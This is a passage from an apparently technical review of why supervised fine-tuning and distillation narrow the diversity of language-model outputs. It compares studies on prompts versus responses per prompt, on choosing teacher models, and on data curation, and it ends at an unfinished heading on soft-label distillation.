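Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the outputs of three pretrained models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their public training data. All three models' outputs were less varied than the data, which suggests that plentiful data alone do not prevent narrowing.

In the main experiment, they took three-token prefixes from each corpus and had models of about a billion parameters write the next two tokens. A corpus rarely supplies several continuations of the same prefix, so they could not estimate variety separately for each one. Instead, they embedded the prefixes and continuations, calculated a Vendi-style entropy for the pairs, and subtracted the entropy of the prefixes alone. The exponential of the difference is meant to be the effective number of continuations.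 With 20,000 pairs, the results were:

| Model | Corpus | Sampling, no top-p cutoff | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

Sampled text was 8–12% less varied than the corpus by this measure. The gap persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters and in longer texts, but shrank with longer prefixes. It was 1.5% for OLMo with 32-token prefixes and 16-token continuations.

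This appears to conflict with Zucchet and Linderman, who also tested Pythia and concluded that pretrained models spread their probability too widely. But they measured the uncertainty of next-token predictions on text from the corpus, whereas Wu and Farnia measured differences in meaning among texts the models wrote.

The last column of the table also raises doubts about the second measure. A model that always picks the likeliest token has one continuation per prefix, so its effective number should be 1, yet OLMo's score is 219. The score partly counts differences between the continuations of similar prefixes, so it mixes diversity within each prompt with diversity across prompts.

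The sampling settings could explain some of the gap. Wu and Farnia describe sampling from the full distribution by setting top-p to 1.0. But they used checkpoints hosted by Hugging Face, and many versions of its library also discard all but the 50 most likely tokens unless the user turns this off. If they left this setting on, it would have removed the most variety after short prefixes, where the gap was largest.

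Even if the gap is real, it is compatible with the bound, which allows some difference in diversity whenever the KL is above zero. A real gap would be harder to reconcile with the idea that a model's remaining errors always broaden its outputs. Wu and Farnia tested only pretrained models, so their results are not evidence about SFT.

### When each side is right

The case for cross-entropy is strongest when responses are short, the source is varied, and many examples cover each kind of prompt. Classification of opinions fits this description well, and a customer-service model trained on a large log of human replies to recurring questions might too. If such a model is still too narrow, training on a larger sample from the same source should broaden its outputs and lower its loss on held-out examples.

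Cross-entropy training does narrow outputs when few examples bear on each prompt, especially if training repeats them many times. The model then moves toward the one reference response it has seen, and its training loss keeps falling after its held-out loss starts to rise. Long responses need a much closer fit because small errors compound from token to token.

If the source is narrow, both sides are partly right. The model's outputs vary less than the base model's, as critics of SFT report, but the training has worked as intended, and more examples from that source would only make the model match it more closely. The comparisons on Olmo 3 can't show which explanation applies, because Karouzos and colleagues compared the supervised checkpoints with the base model and not with their teachers. Sampling QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly on the same prompts would help settle this. If the teachers'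 answers vary as little as the Think checkpoint's, the checkpoint learned its narrowness from them. If they vary much more, the checkpoint failed to learn variety that was available, and the remedy is to collect more prompts and responses or to change how the model is trained on them.

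## Choosing data: more prompts or more responses per prompt

A team collecting 10,000 training examples could use 10,000 prompts with one response each, or 1,000 prompts with ten responses each. The first option covers more kinds of request, while the second gives the model several answers to the same request, so cross-entropy no longer pushes all the probability toward one of them.

### Variety across the dataset and variety for each prompt

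Let $X$ be the kind of prompt and $Y$ the kind of response. The total variety of the responses divides into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the responses over the whole dataset, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is their average entropy within one kind of prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is how much the entropy falls once the kind of prompt is known.

Imagine 400 short stories, with 100 in each of four settings (sea, city, farm and space) and 100 with each of four endings (a reunion, a death, a joke and a mystery).

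| Invented dataset | $H(Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | Effective endings per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each setting always has its own ending | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Each setting has two endings, equally often | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Each setting has all four endings, equally often | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 4 |

All three have the same ending counts over the whole dataset, but a model that learned the first one perfectly would end every sea story the same way.

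*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) applies the same division to embeddings, splitting the Vendi score into one factor for variety given the prompt and another for variety due to the prompts. This kind of calculation, which Wu and Farnia used, can wrongly count differences between similar prompts as variety among responses to a single prompt.

The answer also depends on how an evaluator groups the prompts. If $X$ is the exact prompt, $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero for any dataset with one response per prompt. But a model generalizes across similar prompts, so 10,000 prompts with one response each may still teach it several ways to answer each kind of request. A dataset of 1,000 prompts with ten responses each may teach it only one way if the ten are paraphrases.

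### When extra responses are worth their cost

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, treat the choice as a problem of estimating a model's average loss. With $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the estimate for a fixed model is

$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}.$$

$V_x$ measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y|x}$ measures how much the loss differs between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses per prompt shrink only the $V_{y|x}$ term.

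If every prompt-response pair costs the same, using more prompts is always better by this criterion. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Amin and colleagues estimated that $V_{y|x}$ was 1.1 times $V_x$. At that ratio, 1,000 prompts with ten responses each give about five times the variance of 10,000 prompts with one response each.

The case for several responses therefore depends on prompts being expensive. If a new prompt costs $C_p$ and a response costs $C_r$, the best number of responses per prompt is

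$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

Suppose a prompt costs ten times as much as a response. The budget for 10,000 prompts with one response each would also buy about 8,460 prompts with three responses each, which lowers the variance by 23% at the CodeContests ratio. It would also buy 5,500 prompts with ten responses each, but that lowers the variance by only 4%. For Nectar, a dialogue dataset with a ratio of 0.12, the formula gives an optimum of about one response per prompt.

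The formula helps estimate the loss, but it may not capture the variety a developer cares about. For example, two responses that use different strategies add nothing to $V_{y|x}$ if the model's loss is the same on both.

In their main experiment, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 prompts from an instruction-following dataset called Gold, with between one and 16 randomly chosen responses per prompt. They kept the number of update steps fixed, so the single-response model saw each response about 16 times as often as the 16-response model. Going from one response to 16 lowered the loss on held-out references from 1.556 to 1.441, and the loss also fell in the six other instruction-tuned models they tested. But the Llama model's own samples did not become more varied, as the average embedding distance between them fell from 0.301 to 0.287.

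Training on more responses per prompt made the model fit the references better without making its outputs more varied. That could be the right outcome if the references vary no more than the model's outputs already did. Some of the drop in loss may come from repeating the same examples less often.

### Breadth at a fixed number of examples

Three studies held the number of examples roughly constant, and all of them measured accuracy rather than output diversity.

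In competitive programming, using more tasks worked better than using more solutions per task. *X-Coder* (2026) compared 64,000 tasks with one solution each, 16,000 tasks with four and 8,000 with eight. Results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, worsened as the number of tasks fell. In a larger comparison, 200,000 tasks with one solution each beat 25,000 tasks with eight on all five reported scores, by 2 to 15 points.

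In mathematics, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on more problems, with fewer responses to each, barely changed any of the four student models' average accuracy on five benchmarks. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 64,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B. The datasets ranged from 500 problems with 128 traces each to 16,000 problems with four each. Only correct traces were kept, so the final datasets were only roughly equal in size. Yu and colleagues suggest that the students mainly learned habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, and a few hundred problems may be enough to demonstrate those.

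The number of different instructions probably matters a great deal below some minimum. *Only-IF* (2024) trained models on one million synthetic examples and varied how many different instructions they covered. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions failed on new ones, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. The extra examples of each instruction were new cases rather than alternative answers to the same case, so the experiment tested task coverage, not response variety.

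*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also varied the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, but its datasets grew from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, so it does not compare the two at a fixed dataset size.

### Several samples of one answer

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, came closer to testing more prompts against more responses per prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on either 300 mathematics problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three solutions each, and measured both pass@k and output diversity. Both runs used 300 examples and the same number of update steps, but the number of tokens may have differed.

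The solutions came from OpenThoughts3, which has 16 for each mathematics problem, all sampled from a teacher model. Ju and colleagues filtered these and used a judge model to check whether the remaining solutions to each problem used different strategies. For 58% of problems, the solutions were worded differently but all used essentially the same strategy.

To find solutions that use different strategies, they had a language model summarize each solution in three to five steps, and embedded each step. For each step in the solution with fewer steps, they found the closest step in the other solution, then averaged the distances. Adding detail to a solution barely changes this average, whereas a new strategy raises it. When they used it to pick the most different pair of solutions to each problem, a judge agreed 53% of the time that the two strategies differed, compared with 40% for pairs picked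 using embeddings of the full text and 27% for random pairs.

The table shows results on the hardest problems in MATH-500. The diversity columns give the average step distance between correct solutions, multiplied by 100, for problems the model solved in 2–12 or 13–16 of its 16 attempts.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Diversity, 2–12 correct | Diversity, 13–16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
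| 300 problems, one random solution | 49.3% | 77.4% | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| 100 problems, three random solutions | 49.1% | 77.2% | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| 100 problems, three solutions, both selected for diversity | 52.6% | 79.3% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

Using three random solutions instead of one made no difference to pass@16. Selecting solutions for diversity raised it by about two points, which is only two or three problems out of 134. Output diversity rose slightly on problems the model sometimes failed and fell on those it nearly always solved. Ju and colleagues interpret this as useful exploration on hard problems, but the changes are small, and the researchers used the same diversity measure to select the training data.

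Most of the gain came from selecting problems whose solutions differed. Taking three random solutions to each of these problems gave a pass@16 of 78.4%. Choosing problems at random and then selecting solutions that differed gave 77.4%, no better than using one solution per problem. Selecting solutions can't add variety when all of a problem's solutions follow the same strategy.

With selected data and 300 examples in total, pass@16 was highest with three solutions per problem, though the differences were small. It was 78.0% with two solutions, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five.

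### Choosing different routes from one pool

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested variety more directly in a larger study, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. From one pool of correct solutions, they selected two datasets of the same size, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. The two models fine-tuned on these datasets then went through the same reinforcement learning.

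On puzzle environments absent from the SFT data, OLMo3-7B had a pass@8 16.9 points higher when trained on the diverse selection of solutions than when trained on the similar ones. Over the whole test set, the model trained on diverse solutions solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and failed on 53 that the other model solved. The comparison exaggerates the gain a team would normally see, because the similar solutions came from a single dense region of the pool and were less varied than a random selection would be. The selection may also have changed which problems entered the training set.

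These figures describe models after reinforcement learning, so they do not measure how varied the supervised checkpoints were. Zhang and colleagues made one check before that stage, sampling eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems. The model trained on diverse solutions gave both right and wrong answers on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the other model. Their form of reinforcement learning needs this mixture because it compares attempts at the same problem, and correctness provides no training signal if all the attempts succeed or all fail. But a difference of five problems is weak evidence, and a model can give both right and wrong answers to a problem without producing several good ones.

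Solutions from a single model can still be usefully varied. When one model wrote every solution in the pool, the diverse selection raised average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points after reinforcement learning. Using several teachers can add more variety, and Zhang and colleagues also found that twelve solutions from twelve teachers beat twelve from one.

In *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several models to write at least ten correct solutions per question. They then built one training set from the most different solutions and another from the most similar. They used the same questions in both sets, which removes the problem-selection effect that complicates the other two studies. They report that favoring divergent solutions improved benchmark success rates.

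### Training on a set of responses

Ordinary SFT treats four responses to one prompt as separate examples, whereas set-valued training treats them as one target, so the model has to account for all four.

Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, add six special tokens and place one before each reasoning trace. At every training step, they calculate the loss of each of four reference traces after each of the six tokens. An algorithm then assigns each trace a different token to minimize the total loss, and training lowers the loss for those four pairings only.

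Suppose an algebraic trace has a loss of 1.0 after token A and 1.1 after token B, while a geometric trace has a loss of 1.2 after A and 0.9 after B. Pairing A with algebra and B with geometry gives a total loss of 1.9, and the opposite pairing gives 2.3. Training on the lower-loss pairing makes A a better predictor of algebra and B a better predictor of geometry, so the tokens tend to specialize. A user can then request different kinds of solution by starting responses with different tokens.

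Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, with four traces per question drawn from several teachers. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One trace per question, from the teacher with the most correct answers | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| Four traces, ordinary SFT with randomly assigned tokens | 58.2% | 52.0% |
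| Four traces, set training with random pairings | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Four traces, set training with the best pairings | 64.1% | 58.1% |

They report that after ordinary SFT all the tokens led to one kind of reasoning, whereas set training kept the tokens' reasoning distinct and improved pass@k. However, random pairings also produced more than half of the accuracy gain over ordinary SFT, so the matching cannot explain all of it. Part of the gain may come from how they chose the token for single attempts.

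Training a model on several responses per prompt doesn't guarantee that it will produce several kinds of output, because it can learn one style that fits all those responses tolerably well.

### Near-duplicate prompts with different answers

A dataset with one response per prompt may still contain several answers to the same request if some prompts are rewordings of others. Amin and colleagues tested whether such near-duplicate prompts can replace multiple responses per prompt. They had a language model generate roughly 1,000 tasks, each with four versions of the prompt and four responses to each version, and trained on different subsets of these prompts and responses.

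| Prompt versions and responses per task | Pairs per task | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| One version, one response | 1 | 1.691 |
| One version, four responses | 4 | 1.622 |
| Four versions, one response each, all different | 4 | 1.616 |
| Four versions, one response each, nearly the same | 4 | 1.630 |
| Four versions, four responses each | 16 | 1.566 |

Four versions with different answers worked as well as one version with four answers. But four versions with nearly the same answer achieved about 80% of that improvement over a single pair, so most of the benefit did not depend on varied content. The experiment also measured fit to references, not the variety of the model's outputs.

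Some of the prompt versions are not real duplicates. In one task about climbing stairs, the first version asks for a table of intermediate results and another for matrix multiplication. A model can learn from such data to follow the more specific instruction, which raises $I(X;Y)$ but not $H(Y \mid X)$. Near-duplicates supply response variety only if every answer would suit every version of the prompt.

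### What curation removes

Developers often generate many responses and keep the one a reward model scores highest. If one kind of response dominates the top scores, this method discards the other kinds, and Amin and colleagues show that generating more candidates strengthens this bias. Training on the best-scoring response instead of a random one lowered embedding distance, a measure of output diversity, from 0.301 to 0.259 on Gold but raised it from 0.326 to 0.371 on CodeContests. Because quality filtering does not always narrow outputs, a team has to measure its effect on its own data.

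Filtering for correctness is less selective, but it can still remove a strategy that the teacher often executes badly. It may also help less than developers assume. Yu and colleagues found that students trained only on mathematics traces with wrong answers achieved 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones. They did not measure diversity, and the result does not justify accepting false statements in ordinary question answering. But it suggests that a reasoning trace with a small error can be worth keeping if it uses a rare approach.

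Other filters favor certain responses less obviously. When a coding prompt had no tests, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) generally selected longer reasoning traces, on the assumption that they were more thorough. This rule would exclude a short, elegant solution.

Removing near-duplicate prompts can reduce variety, because their responses may differ. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* discarded about 24% of its coding prompts as duplicates. Its predecessor, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also kept only unique prompts, but then generated an average of 8.3 responses to each in its first stage and 17.6 in its second. This restores the number of responses, but the new ones come from only one teacher per stage. A safer procedure is to merge duplicate prompts, pool their responses and delete only repeated responses.

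The best-known argument for heavy curation is LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and responses in a uniform style, and people often preferred its answers to those of models trained on far more data. LIMA showed that a small dataset can teach a model to act as an assistant, but not that repeated answers to the same prompt remain varied. By keeping the style of the responses uniform, the researchers deliberately reduced $H(Y \mid X)$ for style.

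A style guide has a similar effect on human writers. If it prescribes the opening, layout and length, different writers will produce responses with the same form. If it also prescribes content, such as always ending with advice to see a professional, that becomes uniform too. None of the experiments here varied only the style guide, so the size of the effect is unknown. Teams that want variety could limit the guide to accuracy and safety and let writers choose the structure.

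### A rule for dividing the budget

A team should first cover the kinds of task its users will bring, because too little variety can prevent a model from generalizing at all. It should then group similar prompts and count the different good answers in each group. Groups that already contain several need no extra responses. If a group contains only one and users would value more, the team should add two or three responses that differ in content or strategy. Prompts with a single sensible answer should keep one response.

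With 10,000 examples, a reasonable starting point is 7,000 prompts with one response each and 1,000 open-ended prompts with three each. If new prompts cost much more than responses, the share of prompts with several responses should grow.

No study has tested that split. The preference for about three responses comes from 300 mathematics examples and one model, and the evidence that response variety in the data increases variety in the outputs is thin:

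| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect on output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, Gold | 1 to 16 random responses per prompt | Prompts and update steps | None or a slight fall |
| Ju and colleagues | 300 × 1 or 100 × 3 | Examples and update steps | Small and mixed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Diverse or similar solutions | Pool, dataset size and later training | Not measured directly; pass@k rose |
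| Yu and colleagues | 500 to 16,000 problems | Traces sampled before filtering | Not measured; accuracy flat |
| *X-Coder* | 8,000 to 64,000 tasks | Total solutions | Not measured; scores favored more tasks |

A team that cares about per-prompt diversity should therefore train small pilot models on each kind of dataset, using the same number of tokens, and compare repeated samples on held-out prompts before it buys the rest of the data.

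## Choosing a teacher: what a student inherits from sampled responses

A student that copies a narrow teacher perfectly will be just as narrow, so a team that trains on another model's responses needs to know how varied that model's outputs are and how much of that variety ends up in the dataset.

### From the teacher's distribution to the dataset

In sequence-level distillation, the usual method, the student trains on one response sampled from the teacher for each prompt, as if it were the correct answer. The training data doesn't include the probability the teacher gave that response, or the other responses the teacher might have written.

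Suppose people answer a question in four ways, but a teacher trained with preference optimization nearly always gives the first of those answers. The table shows this hypothetical case under different sampling settings.

| Source of the answers | Probabilities of the four answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Teacher | 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.2 |
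| Teacher at temperature 0.7 | 0.969, 0.025, 0.004, 0.002 | 1.1 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |

Most of the loss of diversity happened during the teacher's post-training. A student that perfectly copies the teacher's full distribution has 1.2 effective responses, the same as the teacher. Its collision ratio is 1 relative to the teacher but 2.7 relative to people.

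The sampling settings remove the little variety that remains in a narrow teacher's answers, because the alternatives are rare enough for the cutoff to discard. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. At temperature 0.7, the first answer (a single token here) reaches that total alone, so top-p keeps only that answer. With a teacher as varied as people, the same settings would keep all four answers, and the effective number of answers would fall only to 3.0.

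Keeping one response per prompt does less damage if the team picks it at random. Across 1,000 similar questions, sampling once per question from the teacher's full distribution gives about 900, 70, 20 and 10 copies of the four answers. A student that generalizes across the questions can still learn those proportions. If the team keeps the most probable response each time, it gets 1,000 copies of the first answer. Quality filters can also shift the proportions. A filter that accepts the first answer 95% of the time and the others 50% of the time raises the first answer's share from 90% to 94%.

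### Machine translation: simpler data by design

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) aimed to build smaller translation models. They generated the teacher's translations with beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable, rather than by random sampling. They also trained the same student on human translations, allowing a direct comparison of human and teacher data. The table gives their English–German results. Greedy output is the translation a model produces by always taking its most probable next word, and BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.

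| Model | Training translations | Probability of its greedy output | BLEU of its greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 221 million parameters | Human | 1.3% | 17.7 |
| Student, 84 million parameters | Human | 0.9% | 14.7 |
| Student, 84 million parameters | Teacher's beam-search output | 16.9% | 18.9 |

Kim and Rush found that a single output accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, and the five best outputs for only 2.8%, although they had expected one output to account for a large part of it. The student put far more probability on one translation than the teacher did, so it cannot have inherited this concentration from the teacher's distribution. Beam search must have caused much of it, because the student trained only on translations near the peak of that distribution.

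Kim and Rush considered the concentration an advantage. They thought a small model does better if it uses its capacity on the region around the teacher's best translation, and that its greedy output is then good enough to make beam search unnecessary. But the student became much worse at predicting human translations, and its perplexity on them rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

They also tried a compromise, fine-tuning the distilled student on whichever of the teacher's 35 beam-search candidates was closest to the human translation. The greedy output's probability fell from 16.9% to 7.6%, and its BLEU score stayed at 18.9. A team with some human references could likewise use them to choose among a teacher's responses.

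*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) investigates why distillation helps models that predict all the words of a translation at once. Such a model can't choose each word to fit the others, so when the researchers trained one on English sentences paired with German, French and Spanish translations, it mixed the languages within a sentence.

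A dataset's complexity can be measured as the average entropy of the translated word given the source word. The full three-language data scored 3.67. Randomly choosing one of the three human translations for each sentence lowered the score only to 3.30, while distillation lowered it to 2.64. Human translations into a single language scored between 2.81 and 3.12, so the teacher's output was simpler than any of them, even though its training data contained all three languages.

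In a separate English–German experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed only how it produced its translations:

| Teacher's decoding method | Complexity of the data | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest candidates | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Always the likeliest word | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

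Changing only the decoding method nearly halved the complexity of the data. The same student scored 11.4 when trained on human translations, which was worse than with the teacher's beam search outputs but better than with its plain samples. Weaker students did best on simpler data from small teachers, while stronger students benefited from the more complex data of large ones. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) later found, in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, that less varied word choice was the main reason distillation made such students more confident.

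The benefits may not carry over to today's language models. A model that writes one token at a time can commit to German after the first word, so it has less need for simplified data. A translator can also score well on BLEU with one good answer, whereas a user who asks for story ideas wants several. The effect of decoding on the data should carry over, however, because it does not depend on the student.

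### Imitating a finished assistant

Researchers later used the same procedure to teach general instruction following. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) places Self-Instruct, a 2023 method for generating prompts and responses with a language model, in the line of work that began with Kim and Rush. Also in 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on their dataset of text-davinci-003 responses for less than $600 (*Alpaca*). In a preliminary evaluation, the student behaved much like its teacher.

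Other groups soon trained open models on the output of proprietary ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved a student's style, persona and adherence to instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. This affects diversity because habits such as a preferred opening or a cautious tone recur in a large share of an assistant's responses. A student can learn a teacher's uniform style without gaining its ability to solve a problem in several ways.

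Klypa and Cherednichenko's six Alpaca-trained models may have converged because they were approaching the level of variety in the responses of their teacher, text-davinci-003. If so, repeated samples from text-davinci-003 on the same prompts should overlap about as much as the six models' outputs did.

### What a second teacher can add

A second teacher restores variety only if its most common answer differs from the first teacher's. If it gives the second answer with probability 0.90 and the first with 0.07, an equal mix of the two teachers' responses has probabilities of 0.485, 0.485, 0.02 and 0.01, and an effective number of 2.1. If both teachers give the same answer most often, the effective number stays at 1.2.

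For an equal mix of $M$ teachers, the collision probability is

$$C_{\text{mix}} = \frac{c}{M} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)a,$$

where $c$ is the average chance that two responses from one teacher match and $a$ is the average chance that responses from two different teachers match. In the example, $c$ is 0.82 and $a$ is 0.13. More teachers reduce the weight on $c$, but the mix can never fall below $a$. Ten teachers split evenly between the two favorite answers still give an effective number of 2.1.

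So the value of mixing depends on how similar different models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended questions from real users. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's responses had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average between different models was almost as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when the models share training influences.

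The similarity scale makes these figures look more alarming than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original study's models. Responses to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts, the original study's point of reference.

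Some of the effect remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of pairs with different ideas. This test measured repetition within a model, but the similarity between different ideas is also a useful baseline for comparing two teachers. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may differ about as much as two distinct ideas do, while a pair at 0.82 offers less variety. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and models.

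Mixing teachers sometimes adds little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the 43 models' responses to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90% of the responses used a river. The next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%. A student that learned equally from all 43 models would still mention a river nine times out of ten. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on a newer set of 15 models.

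The river metaphor is also ancient and common among people. Neither study has human answers to the same prompts, so neither can show that the models are narrower than people. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why the models are similar, but suggest shared data sources or contamination by synthetic text. If several candidate teachers learned from the same earlier assistant, mixing their responses amounts to sampling that assistant several times.

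A team can estimate $c$ and $a$ before paying for a dataset by sampling each candidate teacher repeatedly on a few hundred open-ended prompts, at the settings it plans to use, and comparing responses within and between teachers. The best second teacher is the one whose good answers differ most from the first teacher's, and it may not have the highest benchmark scores.

### Recent comparisons of data sources

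Experiments that change the data source usually measure accuracy or loss, not the variety of the student's outputs. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compared data from one teacher with data from several, keeping dataset size fixed. The table gives scores on two telecommunications benchmarks.

| Source and training | TeleMath | TeleLogs |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, SFT only | 72.0 | 59.0 |
| Several teachers, SFT only | 68.0 | 42.0 |
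| One teacher, SFT then reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Several teachers, SFT then reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The mixture produced a weaker supervised checkpoint but a better final model. The researchers attribute the gain to teacher diversity, which may have given reinforcement learning more varied attempts to select from. But they also generated the responses differently for the two datasets, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

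The Olmo 3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers either, because the multi-source checkpoint began as a copy of the two-teacher one. Karouzos and colleagues expect broader data to slow the loss of diversity without necessarily raising the final level.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) created model-written training sets at seven levels of diversity for question answering and story completion. More diverse sets gave a lower test loss. Yet a model trained on a set more diverse than the real human data still did worse than one trained on the human data, which the paper attributes to a shift in distribution. A teacher's responses can vary in ways that human answers don't, so a high diversity score for the data does not show that a student will learn the range of answers people give.

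*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares open-weight models fine-tuned on human-written responses with models that are only prompted, including with requests for varied answers. A full comparison would also need a matching student trained on a teacher model's responses.

### Separating inherited narrowing from added narrowing

The collision ratio gives a simple way to divide a student's narrowing among its possible sources:

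$$\frac{C_{\text{student}}}{C_{\text{people}}} = \frac{C_{\text{teacher}}}{C_{\text{people}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{C_{\text{teacher}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{student}}}{C_{\text{data}}}.$$

$C_{\text{data}}$ is the chance that two responses match when the team repeats all of its sampling and filtering on one prompt. The other values come from sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff. In the four-answer example, sampling the teacher at temperature 0.7 gives a $C_{\text{data}}$ of 0.94. If the student's collision probability is 0.90, the three factors are 2.7, 1.15 and 0.96, which multiply to about 3. Two responses from the student would then be three times as likely to match as two responses from people, even though the student's distribution is slightly broader than that of its training data.

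Kim and Rush's student is a more extreme case of this pattern. Beam search is deterministic, so $C_{\text{data}}$ was 1, but the student's most likely translation had an average probability of only 16.9%. The student was much broader than its data, though still narrower than its teacher.

Training can also make a student's outputs narrower than its teacher's. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through its data) still had relatively high entropy, while its student's diversity collapsed. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) found that students' pass@1 improved, but their pass@16 was far below the teacher's. Other training methods recovered much of this shortfall, so the students' limited ability can't explain all of it.

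Both papers study on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token. They show that a student can lose variety its teacher still has, but they don't show how often this happens in SFT on sampled responses.

### What would show inheritance

The factors above show where variety disappears, but they do not prove that a teacher's narrowness causes the student's. A student might become narrow because it trained too long on too few examples, and end up near its teacher's level of variety by coincidence. Comparing different teachers wouldn't isolate the cause, because teachers also differ in style, response length and quality. A causal test has to change the variety of one teacher's responses and keep everything else the same.

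One way to vary the teacher is to change its instructions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave some teachers an instruction that produced a quirk, then left it out of the training data and trained the students on only the prompt and the response. An experiment on diversity could do the same with an instruction to give unusual ideas.

Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such a request would change the data, though perhaps not by much. The researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the responses that a model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the researchers did not establish whether the responses were still as good. The instruction would also change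 the style of the responses, so a difference between students might not come from variety alone.

Resampling gives tighter control. A team could draw 50 responses per prompt from one teacher, group them by idea, and build two training sets of the same size. One set would keep the teacher's own proportions, and the other would use each idea as often as people do. Both sets would have the same teacher, the same prompts, and similar response lengths, so they would differ mainly in how often each idea appears. The team would train the same base model on each set, and on human responses to the same prompts, using several random seeds and an equal number of tokens. It would then compare the models' good responses to new prompts.

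If students inherit the variety of their training data, the one trained on human proportions should give clearly more varied responses than the one trained on the teacher's proportions. If the two are equally narrow and much less varied than their training data, the training process is responsible. If only the student trained on human text gives varied responses, the teacher's wording or choice of ideas must matter in some way beyond the proportions. Resampling cannot add ideas that the teacher never produces, so the test works only on prompts where the teacher's 50 responses include most of the common human answers.

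The human responses may be the hardest part to obtain. *Mind the Gap* (2025) assembled 53 story prompts with 50 human responses each. That is enough to evaluate the students, but 53 prompts are too few to train them. Newly collected responses are also difficult to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers for three prompts, but discarded them all because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

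## Distilling from the teacher's probabilities instead of its samples

Sequence-level distillation keeps only the tokens the teacher generated. A team that can run the teacher itself can also record its probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and train the student to match that distribution. This is soft-label distillation, which applies the original method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean to text.

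### One sampled token or the whole distribution

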